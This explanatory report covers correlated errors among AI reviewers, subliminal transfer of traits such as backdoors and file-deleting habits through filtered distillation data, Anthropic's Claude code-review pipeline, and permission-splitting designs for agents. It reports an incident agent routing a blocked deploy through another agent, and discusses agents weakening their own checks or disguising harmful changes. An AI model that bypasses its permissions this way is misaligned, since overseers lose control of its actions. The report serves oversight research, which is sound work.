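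The main drawback of the two-language method is that it leaves most tasks without a specification. This is partly unavoidable, because only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks had a correct specification among the model's first attempts. Voting accepted a specification for many more tasks than this, so it must often have accepted a wrong one. The two-language method accepted wrong specifications less often, but still accepted some. Its specifications in both languages came from the same ten attempts, and most of the wrong ones it accepted were for tasks where none of those attempts was correct.

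Using two different languages does not by itself prevent shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues' coding agents shared many failures whether they wrote in Pascal, Python or Rust. The share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15% when Dai and colleagues built each language from a random half of the first attempts, without forcing the structures to differ. They judged correctness by running tests, so some specifications they counted as correct may still contain errors.

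Disagreement between the languages can also reveal ambiguous instructions. One task asked whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word, but did not mention empty words. In one language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false" for an empty word, while in the other, all ten required "true". The instructions allowed either answer, so somebody needed to ask the user, but voting would have chosen "true" without revealing the ambiguity.

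### Why a test is different from another opinion

A second model's approval is weak evidence that work is correct if that model tends to approve the first model's mistakes. Suppose the first model's work is correct 80% of the time and the reviewer approves all correct work. If the reviewer also approves 60% of incorrect work, its approval raises the probability that the work is correct from 80% to only 87% (0.8 / 0.92). Passing a set of tests that accepts all correct work but only 10% of incorrect work would raise it to 98% (0.8 / 0.82). A third model with the same misconceptions would add even less than the second, because it is likely to share the errors that remain.

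The result of running a program depends on what the program does, not on what either model believes about it. Dai and colleagues give the example of a faulty program meant to find the last number in a list that is smaller than the one before it. The program searched backwards but stopped one step too early, so for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 it returned −1, although 0 is smaller than 6. Two models might both overlook the early stop while reading the code, but a test comparing the program's output for that list with the correct answer would fail.

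Tests and proofs still need someone to define the correct answer. If one model misunderstands a task and then writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass because both contain the same misunderstanding. A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only one, but a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may also be wrong. The most common wrong specification for this task allowed −1 for any list, so it would have accepted the faulty program's answer.

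Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal had the same problem with quotations. Its code confirmed that every quotation appeared in the evidence. In one trial, the researchers removed the relevant evidence for the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" and left only passages about other claims. One passage, which had nothing to do with veganism, mentioned a prank website called React 365. The models proposed a genuine quotation from it as evidence against the claim, the 9B auditor agreed, and the Tribunal issued a verdict of "refuted".

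Outside evidence also seems to help models correct their own work. Pavlíček and colleagues review earlier studies in which models tended to make their answers worse when they revised them without new information. Revision worked better with reliable feedback from outside the model, such as a failed test, and in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

### How far another vendor's model helps

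Some evidence supports using another vendor's model for review. It avoids the most direct form of self-preference, and on both leaderboards, models from different developers shared somewhat fewer wrong answers than models from the same developer. But the evidence does not support treating the second model as independent, or multiplying the two miss rates to estimate how often both models would miss an error. Goel and colleagues found that judge models favoured models similar to themselves, including those from other developers, and in the fact-checking study, changing the auditor's model family brought no clear improvement.

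A model's accuracy matters as well as how much its errors overlap with other models', so choosing the most unusual model available is not a good solution either. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of fifteen models in which a checker's accuracy depended on its ability to solve the problem. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, firms that used the latest models hired the best-rated applicants more often than firms that used a random mixture of models, although the latest models' errors were more alike.

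Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for managers and regulators, recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and judges with different training lineages. This approach fits the evidence better than relying on a change of vendor. The explainer also suggests treating unanimous agreement between agents as a possible warning sign, especially in unfamiliar situations. That goes a little too far as a general rule, because models also agree when they are right, but agreement should count for less when the models tend to make the same mistakes.

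A company can measure the overlap on its own work by planting flaws and recording which ones each model misses. Suppose the first model misses 40 of 200 flaws, and of those 40, one candidate reviewer catches 12 and another catches 25. The reviewer that catches 25 is the better choice for this work, even if it comes from the first model's vendor, provided it does not raise many more false alarms. The company should repeat the test when either model changes. Kim's and Goel's teams tested models available by early 2025, mostly on exam questions, so their figures may not apply to newer agents that spend hours changing code.

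## Traits that pass between models with the same starting weights

A model can also become more like another by training on that model's output. Developers do this deliberately in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, often because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. They usually filter the teacher's output first to keep the student from learning anything unwanted. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from filtered data that has no visible connection to the trait. A later version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

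### How the experiment works

In the experiment, researchers first give one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait, either through instructions such as "You love owls" or through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. They then ask the teacher to do something unrelated to the trait, such as continuing a list of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. Finally, the researchers fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies, without including the teacher's instructions.

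In the best-known version, both copies were OpenAI's GPT-4.1. After training on the numbers, the student named the owl its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without that training, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026). Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, which tended to give harmful answers. They filtered its number sequences more strictly, removing numbers with bad associations such as 666 and 911. The student still produced harmful answers, including some that encouraged violence or crime.

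The trait passed mainly when teacher and student were the same model, which suggests that the numbers did not contain an ordinary coded message, since any capable model might learn one. When Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model did not adopt the trait. A reviewer model that only reads a dataset may therefore notice nothing, even if training on that dataset would change the reviewer.

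In Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, researchers prompted a model to say "owl" and recorded which numbers also became more likely. Putting those numbers in the prompt made the model more likely to prefer owls. But they cannot fully explain how the trait passes between models, because a later study found that it still passed when students trained only on other numbers.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that one small training step on a teacher model's outputs cannot move a student model away from the teacher, and will normally bring it closer. The proof assumes that both models started with the same weights and that the teacher has moved only slightly from them. The result holds whatever the inputs are about.

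Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and d the change that produced the teacher, so that θ_T = θ₀ + d. For any input x, let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If d is small, the teacher's outputs for x differ from the original model's by about Jd. The student starts at θ₀ and trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. A step of size η changes its weights by approximately

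Δ = η JᵀJd.

The product of the two changes shows whether they point in broadly the same direction:

d · Δ = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The input affects only J, and a square cannot be negative. The product is zero only if the teacher and the original model give the same outputs for x, to this approximation.

Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's have changed by d = (0.3, −0.1). For some unrelated input, the output rises by 2 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.5 higher than the student's. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 1) = (0.1, 0.05). The student's second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the distance between the two models' weights has fallen from about 0.32 to 0.25.

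The guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights. Its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, and a weight in the same position may have a different function in each model.

A toy experiment shows that moving toward the teacher can also transfer an ability. A small teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and has extra outputs that nobody trains. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only those extra outputs, using random noise as input, and becomes able to recognise digits. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically why this happens and confirmed in experiments that it requires shared starting weights. Their exact result, like the theorem, covers a single idealised training step. The guarantee weakens over many steps, though they argue that part of the pull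 toward the teacher's ability remains.

The theorem does not establish how strong the trait will be, or whether it will be noticeable. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher that is only instructed to love owls still has the original weights.

### How an instruction can affect the numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how traits pass from teachers whose trait comes only from an instruction. A model processing text computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can change its behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to these activations. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love an animal has much the same effect as adding one steering vector, even when the teacher is only continuing number sequences.

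During training, the student learned a vector closely aligned with the teacher's. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they reversed the change along the student's vector after training, more than half of the preference disappeared. The vector also helped predict which traits would pass. In the Qwen model, steering could not produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers either.

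This also explains why a change of model usually stops the transfer. Two models may both represent owls, but that representation affects the numbers they produce in different ways. Steering OLMo 3, a model from another developer, toward a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen produced with the same trait. Steering did improve predictions between two versions of OLMo 3, so models with different product names can still be related.

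### Replications and exceptions

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but not reliably. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed for a more complex statement, "AI is superior to humans". In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

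Nief and colleagues also showed that the trait may appear only in a context like the one used in training. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and each training example began with an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. With that instruction, 97.9% of the student's replies to test questions mentioned wolves, compared with 13.0% with no instruction and 0.9% with Qwen's usual instruction. A company that tested this student only with Qwen's usual instruction would have concluded that the preference had not passed to it.

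Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions the change to the weights can take. Nief and colleagues found that traits transferred most strongly at middle ranks and not at all when they fine-tuned all the weights, so they concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

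Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) challenged this conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights fine-tuned. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Transfer therefore does not require LoRA, although it does depend on training settings. The 87% is closer to a maximum than a typical value, because Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest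 preference in each case.

Regularisation, which limits how freely training can change a model, made the transfer stronger in their experiments, even though developers often use it to prevent unwanted side effects. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that the teacher's bias is a simple change that accounts for many examples at once, so a student that cannot memorise each example is more likely to learn the bias.

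Some traits have passed between different models. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of producing numbers, and a language model removes answers that hint at the trait. The trait could still reach students with a different base model. Later investigators found subtle traces of the trait in the filtered answers, which people and language models could often identify by reading, so better filtering might help in this variant. Feng and colleagues also saw weak transfer between different base models through numbers alone, so changing the model greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

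### More realistic training

According to Nature Asia, the original study mostly tested simple traits such as favourite animals and trees, which its authors acknowledged as a limitation. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complicated behaviour can pass too, including a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and a tendency to cheat on tasks given to an agent. It presents these results as proof that such transfer is possible and notes that they depend on the precise setup.

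In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) report the experiments closest to practical use. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it plan 400 harmless tasks, such as listing folders and writing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe". They trained a student on the remaining plans, then gave it ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action.

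Dang and colleagues also ran longer tasks in which the agent's actions took effect, and a separate test on TerminalBench, a collection of command-line tasks. In that test, the teacher's bad habit was giving every user full access to a file.

| Test | Measure | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, not carried out | Destructive action chosen first | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Up to eight actions, carried out | Something irreversibly destroyed | 6.4% | 33.9% |
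| TerminalBench | Full access given in the first permission command | 0% | 7.7% |

Results varied greatly between training runs. In the single-decision test, the share of trials in which a student chose a destructive action first ranged from 8.8% for one of the three students to 59.8% for another. Some of the increase in that test came from distillation itself, because students became more destructive even when their teacher had learned to use reversible actions. The effect of distillation itself disappeared when agents could investigate before acting, but the effect of the deletion-prone teacher remained.

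Shared starting weights cannot explain all of these results. The rate rose most, by about 34 percentage points, when teacher and student were copies of one Llama model, but it also rose by 13 to 15 points when they were Llama models of different sizes. The students may have learned other patterns in the plans that are associated with deletion, which does not require identical weights. Researchers biased every teacher on purpose, so the experiments do not show how often a trait passes by accident when a company trains a commercial model.

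### Inherited traits and similar mistakes

A model can inherit a trait by training on a teacher model's outputs, even if those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. The mistakes that even unconnected models share on hard questions have a different cause.

Suppose a company fine-tunes one copy of a model to write code and another to review that code. If the company also trains the reviewer on arithmetic answers from the coding model, the reviewer could acquire a habit that the coding model developed after the copies were made, such as deleting files too readily. The reviewer might then approve deletions it would previously have questioned, even though it was never trained on examples of deletion.

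The two problems also need different checks. Seeded flaws reveal an inherited trait only if one of them involves it. Choosing a reviewer with a different base model removes most of the risk of subliminal inheritance but does much less to reduce shared mistakes.

### Records of where data came from

A content filter can work as intended and still let the trait through. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that Cloud and colleagues called for safety checks to examine where models and their training data come from. A useful record would identify the exact version of the model that produced each dataset, any instructions or fine-tuning that model had received, and the starting weights of the student model. It should also include the training settings, because training on the same numbers gave one of Feng and colleagues' students almost no preference for cats and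 another a very strong one. Such records become more important when AI agents help build their successors, because a misaligned agent could pass on its misalignment through the data it writes.

The record should also identify who or what selected the data. Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher in their preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They trained models on uniformly random numbers but excluded from the training signal those they predicted would work against a preference for a particular animal. This was enough to change which animal the models named. Dang and colleagues' filter may have had a similar effect. In three runs it kept only 64, 127 and 245 of the deletion-prone teacher's 400 plans, compared with at least 397 for the control teachers. Dang and colleagues warn that this kind of selection can create a pattern across the whole dataset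 that an auditor would miss by reading one example at a time. A language model they used as an auditor did not prevent the transfer.

Researchers have proposed checking how data would change a model instead of what the data contains. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes that data from a steered teacher would produce correlate with the teacher's steering vector. An auditor who suspected a particular trait could look for that correlation before training. Nief and colleagues describe earlier work that removed the subliminal learning effect by excluding the few positions where teachers with different biases would have chosen different numbers. Both methods require some idea of the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes an unsupervised way to discover subliminal learning, which would be more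 useful to a company that does not know what its teacher has learned.

A record of a dataset's origin shows only that a trait could have passed between models, not that it did. If a company trains most of its models on its own models' outputs, the record will flag nearly every dataset, and the company will have to reserve closer tests for the models with the most authority, such as those that review code or monitor other agents. Someone outside the team that produced the data also needs to keep the record, because otherwise reviewers are again relying on that team's own account.

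## Claude reviewing Claude: code review at Anthropic

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write and review software. The best-documented case is Claude Code, an agent that Anthropic sells to programmers. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code, according to Wang's October 2026 post, *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The code's writer and reviewer therefore usually belong to the same model family.

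The team changed its review process because agents were producing changes faster than people could read them. In Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, daily merged changes rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The Claude Code team now wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, as long as incidents and reverts (which undo merged changes) do not increase. That person can be the author, so many changes would no longer need a second human.

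### One change from request to release

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to change how Claude Code caches files (keeps copies for quick reuse). Before opening a pull request, Claude, as the maker, builds the program and runs the tests and a linter, which looks for suspicious or badly formatted code. Another agent then reviews the changed lines in a fresh context, without the conversation in which Claude wrote them. This precaution is sensible because Khullar and colleagues found that models overrate work they have just produced in the same conversation.

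The checks that can block the change begin once the pull request is open. Continuous integration (CI) is a set of automated checks that, among other things, build the program and test it on several platforms. Any failure blocks the merge. These checks are run by ordinary software, so Claude's opinion of the change doesn't affect the result, although Claude may have written some of the tests.

Claude is again the checker in the code review. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's post, several agents search for bugs in parallel. They compare the change with the rest of the repository and with the purpose stated in the pull request. Other agents vote on each finding, and only findings with enough votes appear as comments. Each comment blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or closes the discussion with a reason.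 The reviewer has less authority if the maker of the change may close the discussion.

Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent commonly fixes faults before the author returns. Claude may therefore write a change, find a fault in it and fix the fault before any person looks.

Voting mainly removes false alarms. Suppose three agents vote on each finding, two votes are enough to keep it, and each agent recognises a real bug 80% of the time. Voting then discards about 10% of the real bugs that the searching agents reported if the voters' mistakes are unrelated, and 20% if all three always make the same mistakes. Voting cannot recover a bug that no agent reported.

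A separate security review looks for weaknesses an attacker could use, and its open findings also block the merge. An automated classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, and the cache change needs one.

After approval, the change joins the merge queue, where software reruns every check on the latest version of the code with the change applied. This catches pairs of changes that each pass alone but break the program together.

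Engineers usually put new behaviour behind a flag, a switch that lets them turn it off without a new release. Anthropic's employees try it first, then users of the "latest" version of Claude Code, then users of the "stable" version. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can switch off the flag, publish a fix or revert the change. By this stage users are in effect the checkers, and their reports can limit damage but not prevent it.

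### Which changes need a person

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the model's standing instructions | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

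Another classifier can flag a change for human review even when the risk level does not require it. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, points out that some files always need human review, including those for billing, the automatic updater and CI. An agent's approval never counts as human approval.

The rule about CI files is especially important for separation of duties, because an agent that could edit them without approval could weaken the tests its own code has to pass. Leeson did something similar when he had a consultant change the reports on his own trading.

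The classifiers are a weaker point, because a change they wrongly rate as low risk can merge without a person's approval. A dishonest maker would therefore try to make a harmful change look routine.

Human approval is not fully independent either. If the engineer who asked for the cache change is the only person who looks at it, nobody else will question whether the request made sense. Approvers may also depend on Claude for information. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team as saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. Engineers who want to understand part of it ask Claude for an explanation, which takes only minutes. If Claude has misunderstood the code, its explanation could mislead the approver as well.

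The team holds people responsible for what they merge, under the rule "You land it, you own it". Whoever merges a small or medium-sized change usually has to fix any problem it causes. This gives the author a reason to be careful, but it is not a separate check.

### What the company's figures show

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. These are Anthropic's own figures, which nobody has independently checked, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

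The figures are encouraging, because careless approval would normally lead to more reverts. But the number of bad changes can still rise when the share reverted falls, if the team is merging more. If a team goes from 1,000 merged pull requests to 2,000 and the share it reverts falls from 5% to 3%, reverts rise from 50 to 60.

There is also no comparison group, so something other than the review process may explain the improvement. The models may have become better at writing code, or agents may have delivered the work in smaller pieces. If they split the same work into twice as many pull requests and the team still reverted the same number, the share reverted would halve without any improvement in the code.

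The revert count also includes only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by reverting the change, not those fixed by switching off a flag or publishing a correction. Faults merged in September had less time to be noticed before the team published its post in October, unless the team tracked each month's changes for equally long. A concealed fault, such as a backdoor, would not appear in the figures until somebody found it, and whoever planted it would try to keep the software working normally until then.

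Anthropic had published other figures in March, when it offered the review system to customers. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. The system reported findings in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those that changed fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

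The system finds problems that people overlook. For example, it flagged a one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating users, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. However, none of these figures measures how often the system misses bugs, because they leave out the bugs it failed to report.

The figure of less than 1% may also understate how many findings are wrong. A finding counts as incorrect only if someone marks it so, and a busy engineer may simply ignore a bad comment. @IT notes that when an agent wrote the code, it acts on every review comment, including minor ones. If agents make most of the repairs, there will be fewer people to object to a mistaken finding.

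In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Clinton, reports that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. This is the closest thing to a miss rate, and it means the checks would have missed about two-thirds of those bugs. The miss rate for ordinary bugs is probably lower, because these bugs had all escaped earlier checks.

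### Testing the reviewer

The Claude Code team collects pull requests that caused an incident or had to be reverted, and engineers who know the code identify each bug and its location. The AI reviewer checks these pull requests every day, and the team keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score on them.

Like seeded flaws, these cases have known answers, and the answers come from people instead of Claude. But the collection contains only faults that somebody found. Repeatedly adjusting the reviewer to the same cases can also raise its score without making it better at finding new bugs.

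The team also had to stop reviews from going on indefinitely. One internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. About 59% of the code the reviewer kept flagging had been there at the first review, so each round it found a few more old bugs. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed within one round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%. The share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. These numbers would also improve if the reviewer became more lenient, so the team tracks both the number of rounds and how many known bugs the reviewer catches.

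Testing AI reviewers on past incidents mostly shows whether they catch honest mistakes. Clinton says Anthropic's security staff also try to slip malicious changes past new reviewers to test whether they catch deliberate harm. A new reviewer can only post comments for human approval until it has earned trust. People later examine a sample of automated approvals, weighted toward riskier changes, and the company monitors its agents' activity. Planting malicious changes is the right way to measure protection against concealed misconduct, but Clinton does not say how many the reviewers caught.

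In October the Claude Code team still had no circuit breaker, a control that would automatically tighten the approval rules when reverts or incidents increased. Without one, someone has to notice the increase and decide to tighten the rules. The team's engineers want a circuit breaker before they let more changes merge without a person's approval.

A circuit breaker would work best against common mistakes. Suppose 200 low-risk changes merge each week and the team normally reverts 6. A week with 12 or more reverts would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the breaker could respond quickly to a real decline in quality. It would not respond to a single vulnerability that caused no visible failure.

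### The objection that every AI reviewer is Claude

The main objection in paddo's critique is that Claude does all the AI reviewing described in the team's post, including the bug search, the voting and the security review. If one Claude agent has a blind spot, the others probably share it, so five votes in favour of a change are much weaker evidence than five independent opinions. Research on overlapping errors supports this general point.

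The developer has OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini review a change after Claude has reviewed it. Claude then checks the other model's findings and discards those it considers wrong. Logs from 20 September to 27 October contain 51 such reviews. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. Examples include a refund that the software counted twice after a payment timed out, and a flaw that let one user read another user's files.

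The logs cover 51 reviews but far fewer separate changes. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. The developer also acknowledges that Claude reviewed the code at a medium effort setting and that some of the bugs entered the code after Claude had finished its review. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and the developer only spot-checked them.

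A more basic problem is that the logs do not show what a second review by Claude would have found. In Anthropic's 50-round pull request, the same reviewer kept finding old bugs that it had missed earlier. Some of the serious bugs in the logs may therefore have been found because the code was reviewed again, rather than because a different model reviewed it. Claude also agreed that these were bugs once another model pointed them out, so it could recognise them.

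Using Claude as the judge could also make the other models look worse than they were. Claude rejected about a quarter of their findings, and these would include any real bug that it could not recognise even after reading a description of it.

The critique includes better evidence that a model repeats its own mistakes. The developer had several models redo real changes from a commercial codebase and graded them with the original tests. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol repeatedly left out an instruction to users that Claude Sonnet included in all 80 runs. These tests measured writing code, not reviewing it, but they suggest that running the same model again may not remove a mistake. Changing vendors doesn't always help either, since every company's models failed on one change.

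### The case for Anthropic's approach

Clinton argues that several reviewers with narrow tasks are more effective than one reviewer with a broad task, partly because the narrow reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots". That claim is too strong. Different instructions can make agents look in different places, and Dai and colleagues reduced shared errors by having one model write in two purpose-built languages. But agents that run on the same model share the same weights, and Clinton gives no measurement of how much their misses overlap.

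A better argument is that several parts of the process do not rely on Claude's judgement. A failed test blocks the merge whatever the reviewers think. Gradual release limits how many people a bad change affects, and engineers can often undo the change quickly. People still have to approve the riskiest changes. This combination may work well for visible, reversible faults even if Claude's reviewers make many of the same mistakes. It offers less protection against a leak of private data, which reverting the change cannot undo.

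Human approval of every change might not be much safer. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested how carefully 1,053 people read Claude Code's requests for permission. Once per session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. People stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

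The result is evidence against asking people to approve a long series of mostly harmless changes, although approving a command is a different task from reviewing code, and Anthropic ran the test on its own product. It is consistent with the evidence that nurses' required double checks made little difference when they did thousands of them.

A second vendor's model has drawbacks too. If about a quarter of its findings are wrong, somebody has to check them, or agents will spend the next round fixing bugs that do not exist. A newer model from the same vendor may also help. Tenki, a company whose blog argues for review tools that can use any model, claims that Claude Opus 4.6 would have missed a bug in Claude Code that Opus 4.7 could have caught. Tenki has a commercial interest in persuading customers not to depend on one vendor, but its example suggests that two versions of Claude can miss different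 bugs.

Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by deliberately adding bugs to code changes and having Claude review them. It could then give the same changes to Claude again, to another version of Claude and to another company's model, and compare how many of the missed bugs each one catches. Using the team's collection of past incidents would take less work but be a less fair test, since many of those bugs are in the collection precisely because Claude's earlier reviews missed them.

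### Claude Ship and automatic approval for customers

In November 2026 Anthropic released a similar process to customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes three agents with different duties. Code Review looks for problems, PR Steward fixes them, and Claude Approvals approves changes that the customer's written policy allows. PR Steward cannot approve or merge anything.

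The policy is a file in the customer's repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the system reads the copy on the default branch, which holds the accepted version of the code, and applies the strictest rule that fits the change. A pull request to loosen the policy would therefore still have to satisfy the existing one.

Claude Approvals lets Claude approve pull requests, which the product could not do in March, when Anthropic described approval as "still a human call". Anthropic's *Code Review* explains that the reviewer's findings neither approved nor blocked a pull request in the research preview. If the policy allows it and GitHub's automatic merging is on, a change can now be merged into the shared code without human involvement.

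Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, where they can compare Claude's decisions with those of their own reviewers, before they require Claude's approval for merging. The company also warns that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a product manager asked Claude Tag, an agent that staff can message, about a confusing passage in the documentation. Claude Tag opened a pull request to correct it. Code Review found no reason to block the change, a documentation reviewer signed off, and Claude Approvals passed it. The correction merged that evening. This is a good use for automatic checks, because a mistake in the new wording would have been visible and easy to correct.

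Agents with separate duties can still work around the separation. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigates incidents and can write a proposed fix, but has no permission to deploy it. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent over Slack, the company's messaging service. That agent could write code, and the first asked it to push the fix. The request stopped at a human review step, and Clinton concluded that limits on an agent must also cover its access to other agents.

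## Splitting permissions among agents: designs published in 2026

Anthropic's incident investigator tried to get around its lack of permission by asking another agent to act for it. An agent can get around an approval rule in the same way. Suppose a company requires a second agent to approve every deletion. If the first agent can start the second and write its instructions, it can tell the second agent to approve, and the log will list two agents even though only one made a decision.

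This is the self-approval problem that Jing raises. Several designs published in 2026 address it by giving agents different permissions, which software enforces regardless of what the agents tell one another. Most of these designs still leave some decisions to a model's judgement.

### A policy gate outside the model

Jing first tested whether it is enough to tell a model to ask before acting. Models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI were all told to seek explicit approval for anything dangerous, and then judged 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78% of the dangerous operations and 95% of the attempts to disguise one. In these figures, Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent could grant its own request. The models would have done better if a person had answered those requests. Their judgments were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing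 in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

Jing's own design, which has a planner, policy gate, executor and auditor, uses ordinary code to decide whether an action may run. The planner submits each action either as a command or as a structured request that names the operation and the full path of each file. The policy gate checks the action against 17 written rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person must approve the action on the spot, and no response counts as refusal. An approval applies only to the exact contents of the file that will run. The executor checks those contents again, runs the file and marks the approval as used so that the agent cannot reuse it. The agent cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log of its actions.

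Jing tested several versions of the system on 117 disguised attacks and 54 harmless tasks. The strongest version adds a sandbox, an operating system feature that limits which files a program can reach.

| Protection | Attacks that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks only the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
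| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last improvement came entirely from the sandbox, which does not separate duties. The sandbox also caused all the refusals of harmless work, because it let agents write to fewer folders than the gate did.

The figures in the last row come from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 (7.6%) that gave a clear result had an effect. The totals are close, but the simulation had not predicted that any of those five would succeed. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the sandbox did not protect files on a different disk volume.

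Jing did not test agents that collude, so the results show how well the gate restrains one hostile agent, not whether it solves the self-approval problem. No agent can overturn the gate's "deny" by persuasion, but an "ask" is only as reliable as whoever answers it.

### Counting who has to take part

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether a system really divides its powers. The method lists outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file or reading a password, and looks for the smallest groups of people, agents or both that can cause each one.

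The paper illustrates the method with three designs for a bank that may owe a client compensation. In design A, the case handler has no access to payments, so nobody in the system can pay the client. In design B, the case handler can pay directly. In design C, the case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer must approve it.

Two numbers describe each design. System authority, v, is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about. Authority separation, m̄, is the size of the smallest group that can bring about an outcome, averaged over the outcomes that are possible. If the payment is the only outcome on the list, the results are:

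| Design | v | m̄ |
|---|---|---|
| A: no access to payments | 0 | undefined |
| B: case handler pays directly | 1 | 1 |
| C: case handler requests, reviewer approves | 1 | 2 |

Moving from A to B gives the system more power, and moving from B to C divides that same power between two participants.

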